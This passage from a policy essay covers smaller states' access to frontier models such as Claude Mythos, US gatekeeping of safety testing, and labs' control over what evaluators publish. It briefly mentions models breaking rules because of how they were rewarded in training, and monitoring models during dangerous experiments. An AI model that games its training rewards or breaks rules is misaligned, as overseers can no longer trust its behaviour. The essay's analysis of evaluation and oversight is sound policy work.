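Japan may have sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos directly from the US government. According to *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access*, finance minister Satsuki Katayama met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 13 May and then said that Japan would have the model within two weeks. That account comes from an unsigned web page and has not been confirmed elsewhere. Three weeks after the meeting, the digital minister announced access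 as part of a cyber-defence package called Project YATA-Shield, according to PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. If the first account is right, Japan's finance ministry did more to get the model than its safety institute's memorandum did.

Washington's role became obvious on 12 June with the export order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order did not formally name the older Mythos Preview, according to Greenberg Traurig's legal note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White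 House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

### Britain loses early access and regains it

Even Britain lost some of its early access on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

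A likely explanation came out on 24 September. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The request seems to have applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

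The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws gives its first users a head start in fixing them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a delay leaves them with less time to prepare.

Politico described a request rather than an order. Anthropic appears to have complied. The government had forced two of its models offline three months earlier, so it had little reason to risk refusing. Britain had memoranda with both companies, but they contained no clause it could cite against them. Anthropic had promised to continue a research collaboration with AISI, which it could do without handing over any particular model.

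On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister confirmed the next day that the country would keep its early access, as Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports. A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met President Trump in New York on 22 September, but it is not publicly known whether they discussed AISI or whether Britain offered anything in return.

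For the strongest models of 2026, a smaller state needed both a willing company and a US government that did not object, and no memorandum with Anthropic or OpenAI could guarantee the government's position. Neither the legitimacy reading nor the leverage reading accounts for this, since both treat the company as the party that the state has to win over.

### What outside testers may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October a Reuters investigation citing two people familiar with the talks reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (BNN Bloomberg, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

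The talks were about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much of an employee's access. The companies feared that they could take trade secrets to a rival. The companies were discussing having their own staff observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The fear is understandable, but trade secrets are hard to separate from safety findings. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, leading to arguments and redactions. For example, a competitor would want to know how a company rewarded a model during training, and the same information might explain why the model breaks rules. AISI lacked this kind of information when it investigated Mythos 5.

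*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It still wants to check and approve what newer firms write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI says that it removes confidential details but does not seek to veto whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose that it has made large cuts.

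OpenAI's reply is compatible with its promise if the cuts are small. Anthropic's reply is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a new firm that needs Anthropic's approval to publish is under editorial control, even if only temporarily.

The companies later partly met the promises. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

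Private evaluators' experience is only indirect evidence of how companies will treat governments, but a new institute can learn from it. AISI, an established partner, published unflattering findings about Mythos 5 in October (AISI, 2026). Australia's institute would be a newcomer, so Anthropic might want to approve its first reports. South Korea's institute has said that it may withhold model names if a company asks. A smaller state would do best to settle its publication rights before the first test, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

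### Sharing the work among institutes

A state that cannot get early access to models might benefit from another state's access. In May 2026 Australia and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes. According to the Australian Government, they aim to share expertise on new capabilities, risks and testing practice, jointly research how to measure and manage risks, and support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This is the network of national institutes that tested two models in ten languages.

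Australia has the most to gain from the shared expertise, because AISI has spent years building tests that a new institute would otherwise have to develop itself. AISI can also share what it learned in July about monitoring models during dangerous experiments.

The official overview of the memorandum does not mention companies' confidential results, and the network does not appear to have published a rule on them. AISI's testing terms with companies are not public either. Testers who receive an unreleased model normally agree to confidentiality, so AISI would presumably need OpenAI's consent before sending detailed results to Canberra.

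Institutes can share much without anyone's consent, including their methods, test questions, and results for models with public weights. AISI could perhaps also warn Australia in general terms, for instance that attackers may soon be able to break into well-defended networks, without identifying the model that prompted the warning. Transcripts of an unreleased model's behaviour would be much harder to share.

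Most joint testing so far has avoided the problem. The ten-language exercise used two models with public weights, and South Korea and Singapore called the models in their joint report A, B and C. The American and British institutes evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release in late 2024. But the American institute had its own agreements with both companies, and the British institute was already working with them, so neither depended on the other for access. Australia has no known early access to contribute, so their cooperation is not a precedent for it.

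Pooling would still require American goodwill. A White House that asked companies to keep models from AISI would probably not welcome AISI passing results to a dozen partners. After the June export order, delegates from several institutes met in Seoul and called for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). That information may have become more valuable since 9 October, when President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If those reports go to the US government, it will often know about an incident before the affected country does.

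Companies have a reason to prefer pooled testing. Each additional institute that holds an unreleased model is another place someone could steal it from and another team that needs help from the company's engineers. OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore let AISI bring in testers from partner institutes, who would use AISI's secure systems in Britain to check a model in Korean or Malay before launch. The partners would gain some say in what AISI tests, but AISI and the company would still settle the dates and the terms of publication. Australia and Britain could try this under their joint research aim if a company agreed.
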